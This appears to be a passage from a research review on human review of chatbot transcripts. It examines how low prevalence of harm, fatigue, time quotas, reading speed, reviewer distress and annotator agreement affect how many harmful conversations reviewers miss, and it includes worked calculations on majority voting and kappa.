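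Many researchers now assume that searchers have two thresholds, one for how much evidence they need to call something a target and another for how long they search before giving up. The evidence that low prevalence changes the first threshold, called the criterion, is stronger. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). The criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence, a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the biggest effects, a common sign that studies with weaker results went unpublished. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the comparisons they wanted to include.

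Researchers still disagree about whether people miss rare targets because they stop searching too early. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that early quitting does not explain the misses when people search displays that keep changing. Transcripts don't change, so that finding may not apply to them. The cause matters in practice because a reviewer who stops at the tenth of sixty messages will miss any harm in the other fifty, however readily they flag.

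### Are the misses only slips of the finger?

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, objected that many of these searchers had seen the target. People who press the "no" key hundreds of times in a row get into a rhythm, and sometimes press it just before they realise a target is there.

They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among 3 to 18 objects. Half of the participants could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer. The miss rates were:

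| | Tool in 50% of pictures | Tool in 10% | Tool in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance to correct | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction allowed, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction allowed, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

People used the extra key almost only to correct misses. Those without the key also seemed to notice their mistakes, because they slowed down by about a sixth of a second after a miss, even though nobody had told them they were wrong. After corrections, the differences between the three prevalences were not statistically significant, and Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not raise the miss rate when people can correct themselves. Ten people per group is too few to support that conclusion. The miss rate still more than doubled, from 4% to 10%, and a larger experiment might have found the increase statistically significant.

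In 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied with harder searches, in which people looked for rare weapons in simulated luggage X-rays. They reported that people still missed many of the weapons when they could correct their answers. Slips of the finger therefore explain much of the effect of rarity on misses in easy, fast searches, but not all of it in difficult ones.

Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that the effect would matter to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and cited a large 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. Later evidence from mammograms suggests that low prevalence does affect slow, expert readers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how experts read the same breast cancer cases in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a set where it was common. The experts missed 30% of the cancers in the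 clinic and 12% in the other set, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, since people who know they are in a study may read more carefully.

Transcript reviewers, like radiologists, spend longer on each case than Fleck and Mitroff's participants, who answered in under three seconds on average. A reviewer who has spent four minutes reading a conversation about dieting is unlikely to clear it by reflex. Such slips are more plausible with short, ordinary chats that a reviewer can clear one after another with the same click.

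### When most reviewers miss the same thing

Companies often ask several people to label the same item and accept the majority's answer, assuming that their mistakes will cancel out. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) show in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that this assumption can fail when what people are looking for is rare.

Their Study 1 reanalysed two experiments in which students at Vanderbilt University classified pictures of single white blood cells as cancerous or not. In the first, 39 students worked through 21 blocks of 48 images in random order, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells in a block were cancerous. In the second, 57 students started with two blocks in which half of the cells were cancerous, then did 12 blocks of 80 images, with 10% cancerous cells for one group and 90% for the other. The students knew the percentage before each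 block and got no feedback on their answers.

In both experiments, students missed fewer cancerous cells and made more false alarms as cancerous cells became more common. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of those on average. Each picture contained only one cell, so they probably didn't miss cancerous cells by giving up the search early. Fatigue can't explain the pattern in the first experiment, because the order was random. In the second experiment, the rare targets always came last, so fatigue may have contributed to the 51.1% miss rate.

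Epping and colleagues then randomly drew seven students' answers for each image, took the majority answer, and repeated this 100 times. In most conditions, the majority made fewer mistakes than the average student. But at a prevalence of 10%, it missed more cancerous cells than the average student did, and adding more students to the vote raised the miss rate further.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose three reviewers read the same harmful transcript and each misses it with probability m, independently of the others. The majority misses it if exactly two reviewers do, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

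majority miss rate = 3m²(1 − m) + m³ = 3m² − 2m³

If three reviewers make independent errors and each misses 40% of harmful transcripts, the majority misses 3 × 0.16 − 2 × 0.064 = 0.352, or 35.2%. If each misses 60%, the majority misses 3 × 0.36 − 2 × 0.216 = 0.648, or 64.8%. The majority's miss rate exceeds a single reviewer's miss rate, m, by m(1 − m)(2m − 1), so the majority misses more than one reviewer would whenever m is above one half and below 1. With seven reviewers who each miss 60%, the majority misses 71%.

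A company might not notice that majority voting misses more harmful transcripts, because voting also removes false alarms. Take the earlier queue of 10,000 transcripts with 100 harmful ones, and suppose that each reviewer misses 60% of the harmful transcripts and flags 2% of the harmless ones. One reviewer would produce 40 hits and 198 false alarms, while three reviewers voting independently would produce about 35 hits and 12 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct would rise from about one in six to three in four, but the company would catch about five fewer harmful transcripts at three times the cost.

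Real reviewers' errors aren't independent, and some transcripts are harder than others. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the obvious half of the harmful transcripts, and everyone misses the subtle half. The average miss rate is again 60%, but a majority of three now misses 55.2%, because voting helps with the obvious transcripts and makes no difference to the subtle ones. An average miss rate above one half is therefore a warning, and a company can learn whether voting helps only by testing it on transcripts with known labels. In a second study, Epping and colleagues tested ways to reduce the bias.

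### Rarity and time on task in the same queue

Reviewers' growing caution over a shift can add to the prevalence effect, and these two moderate problems can be worse together than either seems alone. If harm is rare enough that fresh reviewers each miss 40% of it, a majority vote of three still catches more than a single reviewer does. If the reviewers then raise their cutoff for flagging by another half a standard deviation as the hours pass, each will miss about 60%, and the majority vote will catch less than a single reviewer does. This example is hypothetical, as nobody has measured changes of this size in transcript reviewers.

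Missed harms may also lead to more misses. A reviewer who reads 160 transcripts a day at a prevalence of 1% sees one or two harmful ones. If she misses some of those, harm will seem rarer to her than it is, which gives her a reason to be even more reluctant to flag.

The order of a review queue could sometimes produce what looks like fatigue without any change in the reviewer. Suppose software puts the transcripts with the highest risk scores first, so that 30% of the morning's transcripts are harmful but only 1% of the afternoon's. An alert reviewer would probably still miss a larger share of the harmful ones in the afternoon, because they are rarer and because low-scoring cases are probably subtler. A manager who saw the miss rate rise through the day might schedule more breaks, which would do little about either cause.

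Researchers can separate the effects of rarity and fatigue by varying prevalence and time independently. Fleck and Mitroff did this in a limited way. Half of their participants started with the block in which tools were common and ended with the one in which they were rare, and the other half did the reverse. The order had no systematic effect, so people missed rare tools at the beginning of the 80-minute session too. But the rare-tool block made up 1,000 of the 1,400 pictures, so participants may still have tired during it.

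The best direct test is *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), in which professional baggage screeners did an hour of simulated X-ray screening. The study varied how often prohibited items appeared and gave only one group breaks. As expected, screeners were less ready to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones did not decline over the hour in either group. Their readiness to report a target also changed with time. At a prevalence of 12.5%, false alarms fell between the first 20 minutes and the second. Buser's thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), concludes that longer screening changes how readily people respond more than how well they discriminate.

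Time and rarity thus seem to affect the same threshold, at least in baggage screening. This doesn't show that an hour of reviewing transcripts is equally safe, because a prevalence of 12.5% is probably far above that of serious harm in unfiltered chats, and screeners spend only seconds on each bag. Buser's results also depend on a measure of sensitivity that allows impressions from dangerous bags to vary more than those from harmless ones. When they do vary more, the ordinary d′ rises as people grow more cautious, so a company relying on it might overlook a real loss of ability.

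### From pictures to conversations

Most of this evidence comes from visual tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists tasks where researchers have found the effect, including searching for letters and simple shapes, spotting driving hazards, and screening baggage and medical images. Even the letter searches don't involve reading, because participants look for the letters as shapes on a screen.

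Emails are closer to chatbot conversations than images are. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 messages in a simulated office job, with attacks in 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were most likely to succeed at the 1% rate. This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond images. However, a suspicious email is short and people can often recognise it from a single feature, such as its attachment, while a conversation that becomes harmful over sixty messages has no such feature.

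Radiologists and baggage screeners study images that stay in view until they move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes, but the prevalence effect still occurs. Keeping a transcript on the screen therefore does little to prevent a reviewer who expects to find nothing from missing a rare harm.

Early quitting is likely to matter more in reviewing conversations than in searching pictures. Someone who stops searching a picture has usually seen most of it, at least in her peripheral vision, but a reviewer who stops reading has seen nothing of what follows. The reviewer also saves far more time by stopping early, perhaps half an hour on a long transcript compared with a second or two on a picture.

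Feedback may be the most important difference. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, almost all of that feedback confirms that no target was there. Without feedback, the shift sometimes disappears and can even reverse. Levari and colleagues showed this reversal in 2018 in tasks where people sorted items one at a time. As threatening faces became rare, people started to call neutral faces threatening. In a test that used text, people judging research proposals began to reject harmless ones as unethical once clearly unethical ones had become rare.

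A reviewer judging whether a chatbot's reply is harmful has a similar task, since harm has no sharp boundary and nobody tells her the right answer after each transcript. She might therefore flag more borderline replies as serious harm becomes rarer. But the blood-cell students also worked without feedback and still missed half of the rare targets, probably because they knew in advance how few there would be. Reviewers' expectations may thus matter more than whether they get feedback. They can form these expectations from a manager's remark about the queue or from their own record of dismissals. They may also hear about false alarms when users appeal, while they never learn of most misses, which would make them more hesitant to flag.

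The filter complicates these expectations. A reviewer who knows software selected a transcript may assume something is wrong with it, or may have learned that nine out of ten such warnings are false. If the software highlights one message, she may judge that message carefully and ignore the rest of the conversation. An experiment on transcripts would therefore have to control both what reviewers believe about the queue and how much harm it contains.

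## Workload, time pressure and disturbing material

A reviewer may have more transcripts than she can read carefully in a day, too little time for each one, or conversations that upset her. These problems often occur together but affect her differently. A large volume of reading should tire her gradually, so she would miss more harm late in the day and recover with rest. A strict time limit can make her miss harm even when she is rested. Distress depends on what she reads as well as how much, and a single conversation may trouble her for days.

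A company can change a reviewer's workload, time pressure or exposure to disturbing material without changing the other two. Suppose a reviewer has to read 40 transcripts in eight hours, or one every 12 minutes. If her employer cuts her day to four hours and her quota to 20, she reads half as much but still has 12 minutes for each transcript. If the employer cuts only the quota, she reads half as much and has 24 minutes for each. Moving her from conversations about suicide to conversations about tax returns would spare her distress without changing how much she has to read.

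### Trading accuracy for speed

Psychologists often describe a decision as gathering evidence until there is enough to stop. On this account, a reviewer in effect keeps a running tally. Each passage she reads pushes the tally towards "flag" or "pass", sometimes in the wrong direction, and she decides when it reaches the boundary on either side. If a quota makes her move the boundaries closer together, she reads less before deciding and makes more mistakes, because a few misleading passages can be enough to reach the wrong boundary.

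In the simplest version of this model, evidence for the right answer arrives at a steady average rate v, with random variation s, and both boundaries lie at a distance A from the starting point. Then

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2Av/s²))

Suppose a careful reviewer gets 10% of her decisions wrong. If she halves the distance to the boundaries, her error rate rises to 25%, but she gets through about three times as many transcripts, which is why quotas are tempting. If she doubles the distance, her error rate falls to about 1%, but her average decision takes 2.4 times as long. In this model, hurrying increases both misses and false alarms, whereas a reviewer who only becomes more cautious about flagging makes fewer false alarms.

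However, evidence in a transcript doesn't arrive at a steady rate, and the harm may be in a part that a hurried reviewer never reaches. Suppose again that a reviewer who reads everything flags 80 of 100 harmful transcripts and 2% of the harmless ones. Each harmful transcript contains one harmful passage, which is equally likely to be anywhere. If her time is halved, she reads only the first half of each transcript and passes it if she finds nothing. Her hits drop to 40. Her false-alarm rate also drops, to about 1%, because she sees half as many innocent passages that look suspicious. Calculated from these totals, d′ falls from 2.90 to about 2.07 and the criterion rises from 0.61 to 1.29. As with lapses of attention, both figures change although she judges what she reads as well as before, so she needs more time rather than a break.

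A reviewer who is short of time might try to read faster. The review *So Much to Read, So Little Time* puts the normal silent reading rate of educated adults at about 200 to 400 words a minute and finds little evidence that anyone can read much faster with high comprehension. A reviewer who doubles her normal pace is therefore probably skimming, and is most likely to miss harm spread across several messages.

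### How much a person can read in a shift

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. He estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, and fiction at 260. At the non-fiction rate, a transcript of 3,000 words takes 12.6 minutes, and the most that an average reader could get through in eight hours is

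8 × 60 × 238 / 3,000 ≈ 38 transcripts

This leaves no time to reread, look anything up, decide on a label or take a break. With an hour of breaks and two minutes for each decision, the number drops to about 29. Brysbaert puts most adults' reading speed between 175 and 300 words a minute, which would give 28 to 48 transcripts in eight hours without pauses. Setting the same quota for everyone would therefore give slow readers far less time for careful judgement than fast ones.

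The best-known dispute about a quota in this kind of work concerns labelling done before ChatGPT's release. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence so that OpenAI could train a filter. Three workers told Time magazine that they had to read and label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*). The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Sama said the number was 70, and OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

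A more recent figure concerns Meta contractors who read people's conversations with the company's chatbot. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* cites a Business Insider report in which one contractor mentioned reviewing thousands of chats a week. The table takes "thousands" to mean 2,000, the lowest plausible reading, and assumes a 40-hour week. The last column gives the longest text an average reader could finish in the time available, leaving no time for a decision.

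| Reported workload | Time for each item | Longest text readable in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Sama, according to the company: 70 passages in nine hours | 7.7 minutes | about 1,840 words |
| Sama, according to workers: 150 passages | 3.6 minutes | about 860 words |
| Sama, according to workers: 250 passages | 2.2 minutes | about 510 words |
| Meta contractor: 2,000 chats in 40 hours | 1.2 minutes | about 290 words |

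The two sides in the dispute over Sama's quota describe very different jobs. At 70 passages a shift, a worker could read a 1,000-word passage in just over four minutes and have more than three minutes left to think about it. Reading 250 passages of that length would take 17.5 hours. But if most passages were close to 100 words, reading all 250 would take less than two hours. Whether the workers had to skim therefore depends on the average passage length, which is not public.

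The Meta figure is also less alarming if most of the chats were short. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations shared with users' consent. In 63% of the sample, the user wrote only one message. A contractor might review many such chats in under a minute each, but would then have little time for the long ones. The figure is weak evidence because it is one worker's estimate, reported second hand. Meta's reply to the contractors, quoted by Smith (2025) in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, addressed access to personal data, not workload.

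These reports describe how much people had to read, but not how many errors they made. Sama checked its workers' labels and paid commission for meeting accuracy and speed targets. A junior labeller could earn at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and up to $1.44 by exceeding every target. This commission rewards careful work only if the checks find the errors, and misses are much harder to count than finished passages.

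In the Sama project, one worker reviewed a sexually explicit story whose opening made clear that a character had not consented, but a later part left this in doubt. The worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. A hurried reader who stopped after the opening would have missed the ambiguity.

Quotas that count transcripts put the most time pressure on reviewers when conversations are long. A reviewer with 12 minutes per transcript needs about 50 minutes to read one of 12,000 words, which puts her about three transcripts behind. She can keep up by skimming it. Since chatbots' safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations, the quota would discourage careful reading of the transcripts that need it most. A company could avoid this by counting words or hours instead.

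### Why reading time is only a minimum

Understanding a conversation can take much longer than reading it. Potts and Sudhof each began their study by reviewing 100 transcripts. These included difficult analytical questions, complicated code, users who switched between languages, and conversations that assumed a deep knowledge of pop culture. They concluded that thorough review of a single transcript can require extensive research and is "often feasible only with AI assistance". They then had two AI models do the labelling under their supervision.

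The models found some kind of failure in about 63% of the conversations, which is coincidentally also the share with a single user message. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were visible from the user's reaction, and the rest were mixed. A reviewer in a hurry might look for complaints and corrections and so find only a small minority of the failures. The chatbot often gave a wrong answer with complete confidence, sometimes with references that sounded real, and the user accepted it. To catch that, a reviewer has to know the subject or look up the answer.

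Most of these failures were not the kind of harm a safety reviewer looks for. Potts and Sudhof left out conversations that WildChat's creators had marked as explicit or adversarial, and they counted replies that merely missed the point of a question as failures. Serious harm may be easier to recognise, since identifying a death threat takes no research, but a reviewer can't tell whether a chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine unless she knows the safe dose.

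One experiment gives an idea of how people perform when they read this kind of text carefully. Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave seven computer science graduate students harmful requests and the reasoning a model had written in response. The students judged 60 cases, predicting whether the model's final answer would be safe (usually because it refused) or unsafe. One group had first received 100 correctly labelled examples, and the other had not.

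The researchers scored the students with F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of safe answers that a student identified, and the share of the student's "safe" predictions that were right. A perfect score is 1, and a low value for either share pulls the score down. The students with examples averaged 0.52 and those without averaged 0.57. Their overall accuracy was 76% and 78%, but accuracy can be much higher than F1 when most answers are unsafe. If 15 of the 60 answers were safe, for example, a student who identified eight of them and wrongly called seven unsafe answers safe would have an F1 of 0.53 and an accuracy of 77%. A student who called every answer unsafe without reading any of them would have an accuracy of 75%.

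The students found the task tiring. Some resorted to cues such as the length of the reasoning or the word "illegal", although these did not reliably predict the answer. One student estimated that studying the 100 examples properly would take at least 12 hours, or about seven minutes each, and another estimated 20 hours. The group that had received the examples did slightly worse, and Chan and colleagues suggest that the examples had led these students to learn misleading patterns. With three or four people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

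Safety reviewers normally see the chatbot's reply itself, so their job is easier than the students' and this error rate can't be applied to them. The models' reasoning frequently contradicted their answers, so even a perfect reader would have made mistakes. A simple statistical classifier that used the model's internal activity did better than the students and GPT-4.1, an AI model, both of which read the text. This suggests that some of the necessary information was not in the text. Safety reviewers probably still face the temptation to judge a long, unclear text by a single word or by its length, and time pressure gives them even more reason to do so.

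### Distress among people who read harmful material

Reading about abuse and suicide can also harm the reviewer. The best measurements come from content moderators, many of whom look at images and videos. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines who spent an average of three hours a day sorting potentially distressing content. The moderators completed a standard questionnaire on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which people relive a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it and remain on edge. Forty-three (25.9%) scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD, and almost half scored above a similar cutoff for depression. In the previous two weeks, the moderators had experienced an average of 13 unwanted memories related to their work.

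Gauthier and colleagues then compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled ordinary data or did technical support. Five of the moderators (26.3%) scored above the questionnaire's cutoff for probable PTSD, almost the same rate as in the international survey. So did 15.4% of the comparison group, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. This time trained interviewers also assessed everyone, and they diagnosed PTSD in only one moderator and in nobody from the comparison group.

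The rate of about a quarter is therefore a poor estimate of how many moderators have PTSD. The questionnaire probably counts people whom an interviewer would not diagnose, and nobody interviewed the international sample. Both surveys also left out people who had already quit, possibly because the work had made them ill, so the harm could be greater than the interviews suggest. The interviewers found more severe symptoms and more current mood disorders among the Seattle moderators than in the comparison group, but with 19 moderators the size of these differences is very uncertain.

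In the international sample, the number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing content did not significantly predict the severity of their PTSD or depression symptoms. Frequent negative thoughts, stress, and distress about unwanted memories were better predictors, but these are partly symptoms themselves, so they may not be causes. Gauthier and colleagues also cite two earlier surveys in which moderators with more exposure reported more distress, so the amount of exposure may still matter.

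Reviewers of transcripts mostly read rather than watch, and text can also be disturbing. All four Sama workers who spoke to Time said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of sexual abuse, and said that reading such passages all week left him disturbed by Friday. The workers could see counsellors, but said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. If so, their workload also made it harder for them to recover from what they read. Sama replied that therapists were available at any time.

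Chatbots also generate such material. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*, reposts a Guardian article about Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas who took a job as a "writing analyst" in 2024, expecting to write. Instead, she had to rate the output of Google's Gemini and sometimes flag violent and sexually explicit material it had produced, most of it text. She did not know about this work when she accepted the job, and it is very close to what a safety reviewer does.

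The survey closest to transcript review found much less distress. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at Google's DeepMind describe training a chatbot called Sparrow with paid raters in the United Kingdom. Some raters tried to provoke Sparrow into breaking a rule, and others read finished dialogues and judged whether it had broken one. After tasks that involved harmful language, the researchers asked raters whether the work had affected their well-being more than similar tasks without such language. Raters said yes in 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%) about provoking the chatbot. Of the 209 people who judged finished dialogues, 13 (6.2%) said yes.

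In an earlier study of toxic language that Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind cite, 62.3% of raters reported a larger negative effect than from other labelling work. Glaese and colleagues were surprised that their own raters fared better. They suggest that doing harmless tasks in between and being able to skip any task without penalty may have helped, but they did not test this. The material was probably milder as well. Sparrow seldom produced harmful language unless someone provoked it, and the researchers limited how many examples of certain harms each rater would see. A safety reviewer can expect to see far worse material if a filter has already picked out the conversations in the queue.

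Letting reviewers skip transcripts reduces flagging accuracy. Two raters said they had skipped a sexual dialogue because it made them uncomfortable. If nobody else reads what one reviewer skips, the most disturbing conversations will be the least likely to get a label, and they won't be counted in anyone's miss rate. Skipping also protects reviewers only partly, because they may have to read a conversation before they know they don't want to.

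### Does distress change what reviewers flag?

These studies do not show that distressed reviewers miss more. Gauthier and colleagues measured moderators' symptoms, not the accuracy of their labels, and DeepMind's survey asked raters how they felt. Distress could affect flagging in several ways, some with opposing effects.

Unwanted memories of disturbing material may disrupt a reviewer's concentration, so that she takes in less of what she reads and becomes worse at recognizing harm of every kind. A reviewer who avoids reminders of a disturbing case may skim conversations on the same subject and miss more harm in them, while performing normally on other subjects. Distress could also make a reviewer quicker to see danger and flag conversations, which would lead to fewer misses but more false alarms.

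The effect of desensitisation, a weaker emotional reaction after repeated exposure, on flagging is just as hard to predict. A reviewer who has read hundreds of violent threats may find a moderate one too tame to flag, which would raise her criterion. But she may also stay calm enough to read a gruesome conversation to the end and apply the rules properly. Because she can feel less upset without applying a laxer standard, only her labels on transcripts with known answers could show whether her standard has changed. Desensitisation also differs from fatigue because a night's sleep might restore her attention but not her original idea of what counts as extreme. Blurred images or softened wording could reduce her distress, though she still has to understand what the conversation says.

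People find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) measured this "illusory truth effect" in professional moderators in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*. They tested 199 employees of TaskUs, a content moderation company, most of them in India and the Philippines. The moderators first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

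That is a difference of 3.2 percentage points after a single earlier exposure. Repetition made true and false headlines more believable about equally, so the moderators mainly became more willing to call a headline true, rather than worse at telling true headlines from false ones. For a reviewer who flags false claims, this would mean a higher criterion for flagging. Lin and colleagues cite research in which belief increased further with more exposures, so the effect may be larger for a moderator who sees the same rumour dozens of times.

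In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, one group rated the headlines for accuracy instead of interest from the start. For that group, repetition did not make false headlines more believable. Two larger experiments with members of the public, 997 in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, gave the same result. This is encouraging for reviewers who check facts, since they consider accuracy every time they see a claim.

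The researchers warn that moderators who come to believe false claims may stop flagging them, but they measured only belief, not flagging. How far the result applies to transcripts depends on what the reviewer is looking for. A reviewer told to find threats and sexual content may read the same false claim about vaccines in fifty conversations without considering whether it is true, much like the moderators who rated headlines for interest. If the company later asked her to flag medical misinformation, she might be less likely to notice that claim than a colleague who had never seen it.

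## How to tell fatigue from hard cases, unclear rules and disagreement

Suppose reviewers flag 80% of harmful transcripts in the morning but only 60% in the afternoon. A company can reasonably attribute the drop to fatigue only if accuracy falls as reviewers do more work, the later transcripts are no harder than the earlier ones, the rules and the prevalence of harm stay the same, and performance recovers after a rest.

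If any condition fails, the drop may have another cause. The morning queue may have contained explicit threats, while the afternoon queue contained long, ambiguous role-play. A manager may have introduced a new rule about fiction at lunchtime. Harmful conversations may have become rarer, which raises the miss rate in rested people too. And if the reviewers still flag only 60% after a good night's sleep, they may have changed their idea of what counts as harmful.

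Practice can also hide fatigue, because a reviewer who is learning and tiring at the same time could show steady accuracy. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018) analysed labels that 44 students in Germany and Turkey had given to tweets about a US presidential debate. They trained small classifiers on each student's labels and treated a classifier's score as a sign of how reliable the labels were. Among the first 25 tweets, classifiers trained on easy tweets scored higher than those trained on difficult ones in only 13 of 54 comparisons, compared with 36 of 54 among the next 25. They suspect that the early labels were noisy whatever the tweet, because the students were still learning the task.

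### Why agreement is not accuracy

Most text-labelling projects have no correct labels to compare with, so researchers measure how often annotators (people who label text) agree. They usually report κ ("kappa"), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance. Cohen's κ estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator chose each label, while Randolph's κ assumes that all labels are equally likely.

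The choice of agreement statistic matters a great deal when harm is rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of two annotators who label 100 posts, of which one is hateful. One annotator finds it and the other marks all 100 as harmless. They agree on 99% of the posts, but Cohen's κ is 0, because two people who used the labels at these rates would agree 99% of the time by chance. Randolph's κ, which sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two labels, is (0.99 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.98.

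Neither value reveals that one annotator's hit rate is 100% and the other's is zero. If both had missed the hateful post, they would have agreed on everything. Two exhausted reviewers who dismiss every transcript also agree perfectly, so fatigue can raise agreement as well as lower it.

Discussion can raise agreement too. The annotators in the same hate-speech project worked in pairs, labelled 100 posts a day for four days and discussed their labels after each round. Average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% to 93%. They may have come to understand the rules better, or each may have learned to predict the other's labels.

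### Three annotators and 3,565 tweets

The most detailed recent record of agreement falling over a text-labelling project is in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in their native Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They first practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then labelled seven batches of 500 while the software recorded the time of every label.

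Randolph's κ fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, chance agreement is 20%, so pairs of annotators gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. The κ for the whole dataset was 0.76, which is "excellent" on a common scale but does not show how far agreement fell.

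This looks like fatigue, and some of the details support that. We might expect annotators who label without paying attention to repeat the same label many times in a row. The average run of identical labels rose from 1.4–1.5 tweets at the start to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly for two of the annotators and from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement was falling.

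Longer runs of the same label can also come from a change in the mix of tweets. In the finished dataset, about 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. An attentive person labelling them in random order would repeat the previous label 38% of the time (0.15² + 0.42² + 0.43²), which gives an average run of 1 / (1 − 0.38), or about 1.6. If only 5% of a later batch were positive and the rest split evenly between negative and neutral, the average run would be about 1.8 with no loss of attention. However, all three annotators labelled the same tweets, so a different mix should have lengthened everyone's runs. The rise was weak and inconsistent for one annotator, which suggests that the other two had changed how they worked.

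Abdulmumin and colleagues found no sign that hurrying caused the disagreements. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch, but most of that drop came between the first and second batches, while agreement was still high. Annotators also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about. These timings make haste a less likely cause, but they don't rule out fatigue, because a tired person can spend nine seconds on a tweet without thinking about it.

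The evidence on difficulty is weaker. Agreement was nearly the same for short and long tweets (κ between 0.73 and 0.77), and for tweets that language-recognition software did and did not identify as most probably Setswana. But neither tweet length nor the software's result measures irony. Most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", and the researchers explain that Setswana political comment often uses indirect or ironic phrasing that makes the two hard to tell apart. A batch with more irony would therefore be harder to label even if its tweets weren't longer.

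The annotators may also have come to apply the rules differently. The guidelines told them to label a factual statement about a bad event as neutral and an explicit judgement as negative. One student might gradually decide that a sarcastic complaint is an explicit judgement, while another decides it is not. This label drift lowers agreement even when no one is tired, and rest would not reverse it.

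The students' agreement did not recover with more rest from labelling, which is evidence against ordinary fatigue. They did the first three batches in two weeks in March and the last between 24 April and 24 May. They split the later batches into more sessions with longer gaps, but agreement kept falling. Their other work may have been the problem, because the fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. A long-term loss of interest could also outlast a few days off.

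### Why did they agree so well within a minute?

Agreement was most closely linked to how far apart in time the three annotators had labelled a tweet:

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and a similar understanding of borderline cases. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label together in live sessions.

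The table does not fit that explanation very well. Most of the loss within the first day occurs between the first two rows, where the gap grows from under a minute to under an hour. People's energy and standards don't usually change that quickly. Between the second and third rows, where they have up to a day to change, κ stays at 0.80. (The second row covers only 120 tweets, so its value is uncertain.)

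A κ of 0.98, which means that pairs of annotators agreed on about 98% of these tweets, is also surprisingly high for a task with so many ambiguous cases. The three students must have worked at the same time and in nearly the same order to label 901 tweets within a minute of one another. If they were in the same room, they may have discussed the difficult tweets. The researchers state that the students labelled independently and could not see one another's labels, and nothing in the data proves that they conferred. But conferring would produce this pattern, and live sessions would then raise agreement by making the labels less independent.

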